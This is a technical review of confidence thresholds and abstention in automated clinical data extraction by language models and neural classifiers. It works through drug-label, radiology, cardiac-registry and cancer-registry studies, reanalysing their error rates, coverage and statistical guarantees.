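The drug-label study by Shrestha and Kim shows how much the decision to automate can vary within one type of document. Its 1,000 labels came from a set of 2,437 for drugs used in asthma, and GPT-4.1 extracted entities from eight standard sections. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A second model, GPT-5-mini, compared each entity with the label and rated it 0 (unsupported), 1 (partly supported), 2 (mostly supported) or 3 (fully supported). Only a rating of 3 counted as correct. Of the 110,664 entities with both a confidence score and a rating, 2,557 (2.3%) were wrong.

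Shrestha and Kim split the entities at random into a calibration half and a test half. For each section, they chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the accepted calibration entities were wrong. If no threshold qualified, they rejected the whole section.

| Section | Entities | Rejected | Error rate among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 2.1% |
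| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 5.2% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 3.4% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | – |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 0% |

(The eighth section, warnings, produced no usable entities.)

A single threshold for all the sections would have hidden these differences. The pooled error rate of 2.3% is well under 5%, so the system would have accepted everything. Adverse reactions and indications make up 89% of the entities and largely determine the average. Pediatric use accounts for less than 2% of the entities but about a fifth of the errors, because 25.7% of its entities are wrong. A team using the pooled figure would have met its target but put about 500 wrong entries on the use of drugs in children into its database.

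Shrestha and Kim attribute the heavy rejection in three sections to higher base error, but that is only part of the explanation. For pediatric use, a perfect ranking could still have accepted 78% of the entities (0.743/0.95). For drug interactions and contraindications, the base error barely exceeded the tolerance. The paper doesn't give this error rate directly, but subtracting the errors in the other sections from the total leaves about 500 errors among 9,360 entities, or 5.3%. A perfect ranking would have had to reject at most about 1% of these entities. The actual score rejected more than half of them, at thresholds above 0.999.

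A team that could tolerate 6% errors might therefore have accepted both sections in full. When the base error is this close to the tolerance and the score ranks outputs poorly, a difference of one percentage point can determine whether people review none of the content or half of it. A team would benefit from measuring each section's base error precisely before working on a threshold.

What counts as an error also matters. The wrong entities in pediatric use had an average support score of about 1.1, so many of them were probably partial or distorted versions of something in the label, which might be acceptable for some uses. GPT-5-mini, a language model, judged the entities, and Shrestha and Kim acknowledge that it may be biased. If it were wrong about even 2% of entities, its mistakes could account for most of the measured errors in adverse reactions, or conceal a similar number of real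 ones.

The 1,000 labels for asthma drugs probably also include many near-copies, because generic drugs in the United States must carry nearly the same labelling as the original. Splitting the labels by entity puts the same sentences in both halves, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate extraction would be on the label of a new drug.

### Chest X-ray reports

The second part of the study used RadGraph, a public collection of chest X-ray reports in which physicians marked four kinds of entity: anatomy, findings that are definitely present, findings that are definitely absent, and uncertain findings such as "possible edema". GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, both from April 2025, were given five worked examples and then extracted entities from 100 test reports. When every extracted entity was accepted, about 20% of GPT-4.1's and 15% of Llama's were wrong.

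| Tolerance | GPT-4.1: rejected | GPT-4.1: error rate among accepted | Llama: rejected | Llama: error rate among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

At a tolerance of 10%, precision among the accepted entities should have been at least 0.90, but the two models reached only 0.876 and 0.870. In Llama's test half, about 140 of roughly 1,080 accepted entities were wrong, while the tolerance allowed 108. Shrestha and Kim describe their method as a guarantee for samples of limited size, but their threshold rule has no margin for sampling error. With 1,000 accepted calibration entities, a binomial bound at 95% confidence would have required an observed error rate of about 8.4% or less.

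Shrestha and Kim split the data by entity, so most reports contributed to both the calibration and test halves. The test entities therefore resembled the calibration entities more closely than entities from an unseen report would. The thresholds still missed their target, and they could do worse on new reports.

Every entity was rejected at the 5% tolerance because of flaws in the confidence score. Shrestha and Kim write that a base error of 15–20% makes the target impossible, but with a perfect ranking, GPT-4.1 could have accepted 84% of its entities at that tolerance and Llama 89%. The rule would accept even a single entity if the one with the highest score were right. Since it accepted none, either that entity was wrong or many entities tied for the top score and more than 5% of those were wrong. Ties seem likely, since one of the thresholds at the 10% tolerance was already 0.999998.

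Setting a separate threshold for each category, at a tolerance of 10%, gave these results:

| Category | GPT-4.1: base error | GPT-4.1: rejected | Llama: base error | Llama: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomy | 16.6% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding present | 17.3% | 52.1% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Finding absent | 16.7% | 62.6% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Uncertain finding | 69.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |

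Llama and GPT-4.1 behave very differently despite similar F1 scores, because selective risk depends on precision alone. For findings that are present, Llama's base error was 9.5%, just inside the tolerance, and GPT-4.1's was 17.3%. Llama therefore didn't need to rank those findings at all. Its higher precision came with lower recall, as it found 72% of them compared with GPT-4.1's 77%. Shrestha and Kim stress the difference in behavior and credit Llama's better calibration, but calibration can't explain it because the threshold rule uses only the order of the scores.

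In the study's main result, GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. Shrestha and Kim attribute this to the regular structure of the labels. But they also scored extractions from the two sets of documents differently. An entity from a label only had to be supported by the label, while an entity from an X-ray report had to match the physicians' annotation word for word. A confident extraction with an extra adjective would be counted as wrong, so some of the overconfidence may come from the stricter scoring.

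Uncertain findings are the clearest case for human reading. Even a perfect ranking could have accepted only a third of GPT-4.1's uncertain findings and half of Llama's. Sending every extraction labelled "uncertain" to a person would still not catch the findings that the model mislabelled. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled about 57 of the 88 findings that the physicians marked uncertain. It missed the rest or extracted them incorrectly, for example by labelling a finding "definitely present" when the report said it could not be excluded.

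### Training a model for each type

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) used the same collection but trained a separate copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B for each of four kinds of entity. They split the 425 training reports into about 2,425 sentences. They chose thresholds using a match score, which is the number of correct entities divided by the total number of correct, wrong and missed entities. Unlike selective risk, this score falls when the model misses an entity.

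The table gives the lowest threshold that reached each target:

| Type | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | none |
| Finding present | 0.36 | 0.91 | none | none |
| Finding absent | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Uncertain finding | none | none | none | none |

A threshold of 0.00 accepts everything, a higher one accepts part, and "none" means people handle all of the content. As the target rises, anatomy goes from full acceptance to partial acceptance to none. People handle uncertain findings at every target, as they did with the larger models.

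For findings that are present, raising the threshold from 0.36 to 0.91 reduced coverage from 98.8% to 64.6% and the error rate from 7.3% to 2.2%. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Llama got below a 5% error rate at any threshold in the pooled test. So a small model trained for the task can have both a lower base error rate and a more useful confidence score than a large general one. However, these figures appear to come from the same sentences that Shetty and colleagues used to choose the thresholds, which would make the figures somewhat optimistic.

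On the held-out data, the loosest thresholds accepted 229 of 255 "reports" with a match score of 0.865. Stricter ones accepted 140 with a score of 0.919. Assuming that a person needs two minutes per report, Shetty and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting cuts the work by 55%, from 510 minutes to 230.

These 255 items are sentences. The collection has only 100 test reports, which Shetty and colleagues cut into 511 sentences before dividing the sentences in half. The results are also consistent with this. Raising the share of an item's entities that must pass from 90% to 95% only reduced the number of accepted items from 141 to 140, because both rules require every entity to pass when an item has fewer than ten.

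The two-minute estimate is for a whole report, and 255 sentences amount to about 50 reports, or 100 minutes of work. Accepting 140 sentences would therefore save at most about 55 minutes, not 280. That would still be a 55% saving, but only if the annotator could skip the accepted sentences and read the others without the rest of the report. Someone who opens a report to label one sentence will often need to read the rest. If each sentence had an independent 55% chance of passing, a five-sentence report would pass in full only 5% of the time. Sentences from the same report are probably not independent, which would raise that figure, but the projected saving of 183 hours on 10,000 reports depends on treating each sentence as a report.

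It is also unclear how uncertain findings were handled. Shetty and colleagues write that any report with a predicted uncertain finding went to manual review, but they also report a threshold of 0.00 for that type, which would accept them all.

For a rare type of content such as uncertain findings, better training data may help more than a better threshold. When trained on only 50 real examples of uncertain findings, the model had an F1 score of 0.61. Adding 50 artificial examples written by another language model raised the score to 0.71. With all 309 real examples, adding artificial ones improved it little.

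### Questions that require judgement

Hospital registries cover a wider range of content. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on a US registry of heart catheter procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones. The models gave 4,171 answers based on the records of 25 patients. Two certified abstractors independently answered every question, then agreed on a reference answer for each. Before seeing any model output, they also sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required.

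| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication or event | Drug prescribed at discharge | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Yes/no condition | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Sex | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Creatinine | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the procedure | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
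| Timing | Arrival date and time | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

At a tolerance of 5%, a team could accept all of the first category and come very close to doing so with the second. At 10%, it could accept all of the first four. The harder questions went to the stronger model, so the drop in the last two categories isn't due to a weaker model.

Like the pooled error rate for drug labels, however, the category averages obscure differences in accuracy. The "administrative" category includes sex, which was right for every patient, and a name, which was right for 48%. "History of a heart attack" is a yes/no question, but accuracy was only 68%, in part because patients report heart attacks that nobody has confirmed. A team would want to decide what to automate question by question, but 25 patients are far too few for that. The models answered 61 questions correctly for all 25 patients, which only shows,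 with 95% confidence, that the error rate for each question is below 11.3%. The categories are most useful for deciding where to focus labelling.

This study measures base error well but provides almost no information on how well answers can be ranked by confidence. The only confidence signal came from instructing the models to decline when unsure, and they declined 1% of the time. On timing questions they declined 4.9% of the time, although 38% of their answers were wrong. With a perfect ranking, a team that tolerates errors in 5% of accepted answers could accept 81% of the answers on clinical interpretation and 65% on timing. Matheson and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty by how much repeated answers differ in meaning, but they didn't test this.

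Matheson and colleagues don't think the hard questions are hard because they lack a single right answer, since the two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them. But they didn't record agreement by category. The 2% disagreement comes to about 84 answers. If all of them concerned interpretation and timing, the abstractors would have disagreed on about 13% of those questions, which is half the model's error rate of roughly 26%. Real ambiguity could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Carta Healthcare ran the study, employed the abstractors, and chose which documents the models saw for each question. A system that had to find the documents itself would face a harder task.

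*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing measurement of ranking, although for research articles instead of patient records. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 22 variables from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. The confidence score was the number of models that gave the same answer. The researchers had sorted the variables into three levels of complexity beforehand.

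| Complexity | Items on which all four models agreed | Share of those that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

When the models agreed unanimously, the error rate was 3.4% for simple variables and 62% for complex ones, so a common threshold would mix answers with very different error rates. The models also agreed on only 21 of more than 600 complex items, so there would be little to automate even if those answers were right. With a tolerance of 5%, a team could accept about four fifths of the simple items, but these would barely meet the tolerance because the 95% upper bound on their error rate is also about 5%.

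These figures count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. When reviewers also accepted answers with the same meaning, such as an abbreviation for the full term, the number of wrong unanimous answers across all three levels fell from 129 to 43, and the error rate fell from 14.2% to 4.7%. Sanlier and colleagues found the smallest gains for complex variables, so looser matching doesn't make those variables ready for automation.

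Newer models are still more accurate on some kinds of content than others. *EviStreams* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on data extraction for medical reviews. Overall F1 scores ranged from 0.741 to 0.898 depending on the set of studies and the form, while the models differed by no more than about 0.05 on any one set. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about patient records and scores them separately by the kind of answer the record supports. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.762 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.667 when the evidence was ambiguous, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.772 and 0.609. All sixteen models did worse when the evidence was ambiguous, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored less than half of what it did when the answer was "yes".

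### Dates, codes and the size of an error

The number of possible answers is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) had five models extract eight registry variables for 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models had F1 scores of around 0.8 on fields with fewer than ten possible codes, such as tumour grade, and averaged about 0.77 on fields with 36 to 96 codes, such as the exact site of the tumour.

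Dates were much harder. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, but were within 30 days about 85% of the time. A cancer registry needs the exact date, while someone screening patients for a trial may only need to know roughly when treatment began. The same output therefore has a base error of 45% for the registry and 15% for the trial. At an error tolerance of $\alpha = 5\%$, even with a perfect ranking, the registry could accept at most 58% of the dates and the trial 89%. A team therefore has to decide how close a date must be to count as correct, as well as setting $\alpha$.

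These results may overstate how well the models perform. Fuchs and colleagues gave them only reports from 60 days before the recorded diagnosis to 365 days after it. That kept the input short, but selecting those reports required the registry's diagnosis date, which a system processing new patients wouldn't have.

Asking a simpler question can lower the base error. Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested twelve models on clinic notes from 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. On ten yes/no questions, seven models did about as well as the three specialists, whose accuracy was 96.2%. Two of those seven were 91.1% and 88.0% accurate at naming the type of disease. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a physician had refined the yes/no prompts over several rounds and adapted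 the longer question from them without further testing. Still, a registry that only needs to record whether a patient has the disease could automate that question and leave the type to a specialist.

### When the base error is already below the tolerance

Some systems now make so few errors that they could meet a typical error tolerance without rejecting anything. The heart MRI system by Yu and colleagues had a base error of 0.35%. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* reports an accuracy of 99.24% for Gemini 3 Pro on 45 variables from liver patients' discharge summaries. A team with a tolerance of 1% could accept every output from either system, if the figures held for its own records.

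The decision then depends on showing that the base error is low enough, and an error rate pooled across variables is again weak evidence. In the liver study, the model made no errors on 35 of the 45 variables. All of the roughly 17 errors were in the other ten, which had an average error rate of about 3.4%, too high for a tolerance of 1%. Even for a variable with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%, because the study used only 50 summaries. The researchers also wrote the summaries themselves to imitate real ones, and real notes may contain problems that the imitations lack.

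Before extraction starts, researchers can set criteria for accepting all the extracted data. *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* sets such criteria for data from published studies. Two people will check at least 200 randomly chosen items, or 10% of the total if that is more. They will accept the automated extraction if the error rate in the checked items is at most 5% and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is at most 8%. Otherwise, they will check more items and adjust the system. If the error rate stays above 5%, people will review all remaining items.

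Fixing the rule in advance prevents the team from relaxing its standard after seeing the results. But the protocol overstates the chance of passing, which it puts at about 80% for a system with a true error rate of 5%. With 200 items, passing the first check requires nine errors or fewer, which such a system would achieve less than half the time. To pass reliably, a team needs a system with an error rate clearly below the limit. The rule also pools all the fields, so an unreliable field could pass with the rest.

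Errors in the reference labels can make a low base error impossible to demonstrate. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a manual review of routine radiation oncology data that found about 7.5% of the reference values were inaccurate. Measured against those labels, a flawless system would appear to be wrong about 7.5% of the time and fail a 5% tolerance. The team would have to recheck the disagreements between the system and the labels before deciding whether the system met the tolerance.

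Even after a team has shown that it can accept every value, reviewers can use the confidence score to find the remaining errors. In the heart MRI system, reviewing the values below the threshold removes one error for every two or three checks, whereas random checks at a base error of 0.35% would find one in almost 300. This review is worthwhile for most uses, even if the data would meet the target without it.

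In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), missing facts were a larger problem than false ones. In a sample of model answers, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the patient's record, but even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included an average of only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. A team that accepted all of its output would have very few false entries but would lack more than a fifth of the information it wanted.

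## Automatic coding of pathology reports in US cancer registries

US cancer registries have used selective prediction in their routine work since 2021. Most of them belong to the Surveillance, Epidemiology and End Results (SEER) program, through which the National Cancer Institute (NCI) collects data on new cancers, treatment and survival. According to a March 2024 NCI presentation, SEER's 18 registries cover about 48% of the US population and record more than 850,000 new cases a year. Each case combines information from an average of 3.6 records, and registry staff still do most of the reading by hand.

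The software comes from MOSSAIC, a project that the institute runs with the US Department of Energy. It predicts five codes from the text of a pathology report. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, illustrates the task with a training report about a 47-year-old woman who had a mass in the upper outer quadrant of her left breast. The pathologist found infiltrating duct carcinoma in the breast and metastatic cancer in one lymph node. The codes for this report would be:

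| Field | Meaning | Possible codes | Code for this report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Organ where the cancer began | 70 | C50, breast |
| Subsite | Part of that organ | 324 | C504, upper outer quadrant |
| Histology | Type of tumour | 626 | 8500, infiltrating duct carcinoma |
| Laterality | Side of the body | 7 | 2, left |
| Behavior | Benign, malignant or in between | 4 | 3, malignant |

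The site is where the cancer began, so "lymph node" would be a wrong answer even though the report describes cancer there.

### One report's path through the system

The National Cancer Institute's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for the registries' shared data system, sets out the steps for a new electronic report:

1. One model decides whether the report concerns a cancer that the registry must record. If not, the system uses the report only to update information about the patient.
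2. A second model predicts the five codes and returns six true/false flags, one for the whole report and one for each field.
3. If the flag for the whole report is true, the system enters the codes without human review.
4. If that flag is false but the flags for site, histology, laterality and behavior are all true, the system still enters the codes for most reports. It sends a random sample of them to a person as a quality check.
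5. If the model isn't confident about one or more of those four fields, a person codes the report.

The flow chart in the National Cancer Institute's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) shows a 10% quality sample drawn only from the reports in step 4. Reports that pass because of the whole-report flag skip this check, so the sample can't reveal errors among the system's most confident codes.

Subsite isn't among the four required fields because the system can enter a more general code when the subsite is uncertain. If the model identifies the breast with enough confidence but not the quadrant, the system enters C509, "breast, unspecified", which is less detailed but still correct. Seven groups of sites, including the liver (C22) and the blood and bone marrow (C42), have no such general code, so a person has to choose the code.

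People also code some documents regardless of the model's confidence. Registries can ask to review every report with certain combinations of site and histology, and the models don't handle radiology reports or scanned paper documents.

The first step is also an automatic decision, and its errors can be more serious than a wrong histology code, because a report wrongly marked as not reportable could leave a cancer out of the registry. Hanson describes four versions of this model that registries can choose from, each with a different balance between false negatives and false positives. Kentucky has since trained a model on its own reports. Some registries delete the reports that the model screens out, though they can keep a random sample for checking.

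### A model that learns to abstain

The coding model is a *hierarchical self-attention network*. It combines the words of each line into a numerical summary, combines those summaries into one for the whole report, and predicts all the fields from it. The version in the registries is also a *deep abstaining classifier*, so each field has an extra class, "abstain", and the model learns during training when to choose it.

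Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, or loss. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to the reference label and $a$ the probability that it gives to abstaining. The loss for one report is

$$L = (1-a)\left(-\ln\frac{p_y}{1-a}\right) + \lambda \ln\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

The first part is the usual penalty for giving the right code a low probability, and it shrinks as the model moves probability to abstention. The second part is a penalty for abstaining, and $\lambda$ controls its size.

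A short calculation shows when abstaining is worthwhile. Take a group of reports that the model can't tell apart, and let $c$ be its average loss on them if it never abstained. The loss with abstention is $(1-a)c - \lambda\ln(1-a)$, which is lowest at

$$a = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda/c & \text{if } c > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $\lambda = 0.2$ and 97% of the reports that mention both the stomach and the colon are labeled "stomach", the lowest possible $c$ is 0.13 and the model always answers. If the labels are evenly split, the lowest possible $c$ rises to 0.69 and the model gives abstention a probability of 0.71. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.28. Each organ then gets 0.36, more than abstention, so the model would always answer and be wrong half the time.

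During training, the software adjusts $\lambda$ until the accepted answers reach a target accuracy, so the target is fixed in the finished model. A registry that wanted 99% accuracy for one study and 95% for another would need to train two models. With an ordinary classifier, it could use one model and move a threshold on the scores, which takes almost no computation.

In return, the model might learn what makes a report difficult. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Why I'm not Answering* using LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. They trained and tested an abstaining classifier on about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. Words about metastasis, lymph nodes and several organs were typical reasons for the classifier to reject a report when predicting the site. The training report on the 47-year-old woman contains the first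 two. The word "breast" appeared in 64% of the rejected breast cancer reports, so missing information was not the main problem.

The extra class barely improved the accuracy of the answers. On the reports that the abstaining classifier accepted, it was right about the site 98.80% of the time, compared with 98.75% for an ordinary classifier. For histology, the figures were 90.27% and 90.23%. The benefit of the extra class must therefore come from selecting which reports to accept, and a threshold might do that equally well.

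### Thresholds set after training

Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, compared the two approaches on data from seven registries. They trained ordinary classifiers on 1.86 million reports from Louisiana, Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey and Seattle. They set thresholds on another 398,266 reports and tested them on 371,820 more recent ones from the same places. They aimed for 97% accuracy in each of four fields (they left out behavior) because registrars coding by hand achieve about that.

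None of the classifiers reached the 97% accuracy target in any field when it answered every time. The team tried four confidence scores: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, the ratio of the top probability to the entropy, and the estimated chance that the answer was right. They calculated the last by fitting separate curves to the probabilities of right and wrong answers and combining them with Bayes' theorem. With each of the four scores, the classifiers met the target in every field on the newer reports, and using the gap usually led to the fewest rejections. But coverage was only 40.3% for subsite and 31.1% for histology.

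Sampling error is negligible here, unlike in most of the studies described so far. About 115,000 test reports passed the histology threshold, which is enough to measure their error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

The low coverage for histology is due mainly to the model's confidence scores ranking its predictions poorly, rather than to low base accuracy. Hanson reports 79.25% for the registries' model on this field, in a measure that equals accuracy when each report gets exactly one code. If the confidence scores ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, a model with that accuracy could accept 82% of reports at a 3% error tolerance (0.7925/0.97). The actual scores allowed less than half that coverage.

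Some of the shortfall probably comes from the reference labels. Registrars code a tumour after reading all its records, and every report then gets the same label. An early biopsy report may say only "carcinoma", while the label comes from the surgical specimen and names a specific type. A model that reads the biopsy report correctly will still be counted as wrong, and nothing in the report would lower its confidence.

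Registrars also make errors, at a rate of about 3%. These errors alone could reach the target's error limit, so an imperfect model could meet the target only on reports whose labels were more accurate than average.

For the comparison with the abstaining classifier, Peluso and colleagues set the thresholds to match the accuracy it had reached on the validation reports. These are the test results for subsite, where the entropy ratio was the best score:

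| Method | Reports accepted | Coverage | Accuracy | Subsites among accepted reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy ratio | 138,949 | 37.4% | 98% | 132 of 312 |
| Abstaining classifier | 134,152 | 36.1% | 98% | 108 of 312 |

The difference in coverage is small, but the threshold kept 24 more subsites. Peluso and colleagues think the abstaining classifier favours common classes. The loss function may contribute to this, because a rare subsite has a high loss early in training. The model can reduce its penalty by abstaining on those reports, but it then learns less from them.

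Even with the better method, 180 of the 312 subsites disappeared from the accepted data. A researcher who used only the automatic codes, perhaps to get results sooner, would find no cases for more than half the subsites.

The team also ran tests on 131,050 reports from California and 158,056 from New Mexico, two registries that had supplied no training data. Among the scores that achieved 97% accuracy on these reports, the best still rejected fewer reports than the abstaining classifier. Peluso and colleagues describe these results as harder to interpret. Without labelled reports, a new registry also couldn't tell which score was best.

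### Histology, the hardest field

In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) report coverage for all five fields. They trained a simpler network on five registries and tested it on 441,732 reports from a sixth, chosen because accuracy had fallen most there in earlier work. For each field, they used the lowest threshold that gave 97% accuracy on validation reports from the five training registries.

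| Field | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Site | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Laterality | 87.8% | 96.1% |
| Subsite | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Histology | 23.9% | 95.1% |

Only the behavior codes met the target in the new registry. For histology, about 5,100 of the 105,000 accepted codes were wrong, compared with the 3,200 that a 3% error rate would allow. Stricter thresholds could correct this but would reduce coverage further.

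Histology is so difficult partly because many codes have few examples. Two codes, for unspecified adenocarcinoma and ductal carcinoma, make up 41% of the data, while 127 of the 639 codes have fewer than ten examples each in almost two million reports. A network can memorize so few reports without learning anything that applies to new ones.

Standard training also encourages overconfidence, because it rewards the network for giving the labelled code a probability of 100%, even when the text is ambiguous. De Angeli and colleagues tried to correct this by training 1,000 copies of the network from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. If half the copies predicted "upper gum" and half "lower gum", each code's average probability was about 50%. Histology coverage rose from 23.9% to 34.2%.

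Running 1,000 networks takes too much computation for a registry, so the team trained a single new network to reproduce their averaged probabilities, a technique called *distillation*. The new network accepted 27.2% of histology codes, at a slightly higher accuracy of 95.8%. This added about 14,700 accepted codes in this one registry, with no extra computation per report. A small group of networks might be a practical alternative, since the number of confident errors fell most steeply over the first ten.

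De Angeli and colleagues also read some of the reports for which all 1,000 networks agreed on a code that differed from the label, and in every one the label was wrong. For example, a registrar had coded a report on a single specimen from the oesophagus as stomach cancer. The paper doesn't give the number of reports read, so this check doesn't give a label error rate, but it does show that some of the codes counted as errors were correct.

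### From single fields to whole reports

A registrar who opens a report to choose its histology code has to read most of it anyway, so automating the other fields saves little time. The large savings come from reports that nobody has to open. For that, every required field must pass, and the share of reports that do so can't exceed the coverage of the hardest field:

$$\text{whole-report coverage} \le \min_j\,(\text{coverage of field } j).$$

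In the registry that De Angeli and colleagues tested, this limit is 23.9%, the coverage for histology. Raising site coverage from 90.6% to 100% wouldn't change it, but distillation raises histology coverage, and therefore the limit, by 3.3 percentage points.

Actual coverage is usually below the limit because different reports fail on different fields. If the fields passed independently, 18.9% of the reports would pass on site, histology, laterality and behavior. Requiring subsite as well would cut that to 6.5%, so the registries could gain much more coverage by accepting "breast, unspecified".

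Dhaubhadel and colleagues measured how much the rejections for different fields overlapped. Their abstaining classifier accepted 75.5% of reports for site, 61.3% for histology, 56.1% for laterality and all of them for behavior. It accepted 33.2% for all four fields together, which is more than the 25.9% expected if the rejections were unrelated but far below the maximum of 56.1% set by laterality alone. Laterality had the lowest acceptance rate in this study only because the team allowed a much higher error rate for histology, nearly 10%.

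Errors accumulate across the fields of a report. If each of five fields is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, only 90.4% of reports ($0.98^5$) will have all five right. This is close to the worst case of 90%, in which no two errors fall in the same report. In the best case, all the errors fall in the same 2% of reports, and 98% are fully correct. With independent errors, each field would need to be about 99.6% accurate for 98% of reports to be fully correct.

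Errors tend to occur together. Among the reports that Dhaubhadel and colleagues accepted for all four fields, 90.1% had every code right. Multiplying the four separate accuracies would give 85.9%. The reports that pass on every field may also be easier than average. Even so, a system that appears 98% accurate on site and laterality could leave an error in one report out of ten.

The flag for the whole report addresses this problem. The National Cancer Institute's manual states that when this flag is true, accuracy is above 97% for each field and also for "all fields combined". The combined figure probably measures how often every code in a report is correct, since otherwise it would add nothing to the figures for each field. The manual gives no combined figure for reports that pass on the field flags alone. If each of their four required fields were 97% accurate, up to 12% of these reports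 could contain an error. It therefore makes sense to draw the 10% quality sample from these reports, although the manual doesn't include the results.

### Which cancers are left for people

A threshold that accepts a quarter of reports overall accepts a larger share for some cancers than for others. *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports* (Yoon, Peluso and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for each diagnosis. The study used 29,206 reports on patients under 20 and a 47-code classification for childhood cancers.

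The threshold rejected 14.8% of reports and raised the overall F1 score from 0.936 to 0.987. The model accepted 89% of the reports on lymphoid leukaemia, the most common diagnosis, but only 56% of those on the 13 diagnoses with fewer than 50 examples each. Even when it accepted reports on rare diagnoses, its coding was not always reliable. For example, it accepted 14 of the 25 reports on unspecified lymphomas, with an F1 score of 0.25.

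Even before any rejection, predicting the 47 childhood codes directly worked better than predicting the standard adult codes and using software to convert them to the childhood classification. The F1 scores were 0.936 and 0.882, respectively.

Rejection can also distort a simple count. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* used 60,471 reports from four registries and describes a model that sorts reports by whether the cancer has spread. Accepting 72.9% of them raised average recall from 0.894 to 0.969. According to Hanson's figures, the model rejected 48% of the reports with metastasis but only 18% of those without.

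About 25% of all reports described metastasis, but the rejections would reduce that share to about 18% among accepted reports. A researcher who estimated the rate from accepted reports alone would underestimate it by more than a quarter, even if the model made no mistakes on them. The same thing happened with the Stanford surgery variables, where positive charts were rejected far more often than negative ones. To estimate a rate, a registry has to include the rejected reports that people coded, or at least a random sample of them.

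### How much the registries automate

In March 2024, the National Cancer Institute reported that the system automatically coded 23–27% of pathology reports in 19 registries, with more than 98% accuracy "across all data elements". That rate is below the 31.1% histology coverage in Peluso and colleagues' test, as expected from the limit on whole reports, although the models and data differ. The accuracy figure could apply to each field separately, in which case up to a tenth of the automatically coded reports could contain an error, or to all five fields together, in which case fewer than 2% do.

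The institute estimated the saving at about 14,000 hours of work a year. At 2,000 hours per person, that equals the work of seven full-time staff across the 19 registries. The saving is worthwhile but small compared with the amount of reading that remains.

The hours are difficult to check because the number of reports is unclear. In a September 2024 presentation, Hanson gave a rate of about 32%, or 270,000 reports, on one slide and 23–27%, or 230,000 reports, on a later one. These counts are roughly 32% and 27% of 850,000, which is the number of new cancer *diagnoses* a year. Peluso and colleagues write that 13 registries alone process more than 3 million *reports* a year. A quarter of those would be 750,000, and coding them by hand would take 25,000 hours at De Angeli and colleagues' estimate of two minutes per report. However, the first model may screen out some of the 3 million.

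The institute had planned to reach 50% by the end of 2024. Whole-report coverage can't exceed histology coverage, so the model would have had to accept at least half of all histology codes, far more than the 24–34% in the tests that aimed for 97% accuracy. Hanson's 32%, from almost four months before the deadline, is the latest rate in these official documents. The National Cancer Institute's *Change Control Advisory Board (CCAB) Users Group Teleconference* (2025) discusses growing numbers of reports and better screens for manual coding, but neither it nor the December 2025 manual gives a new rate.

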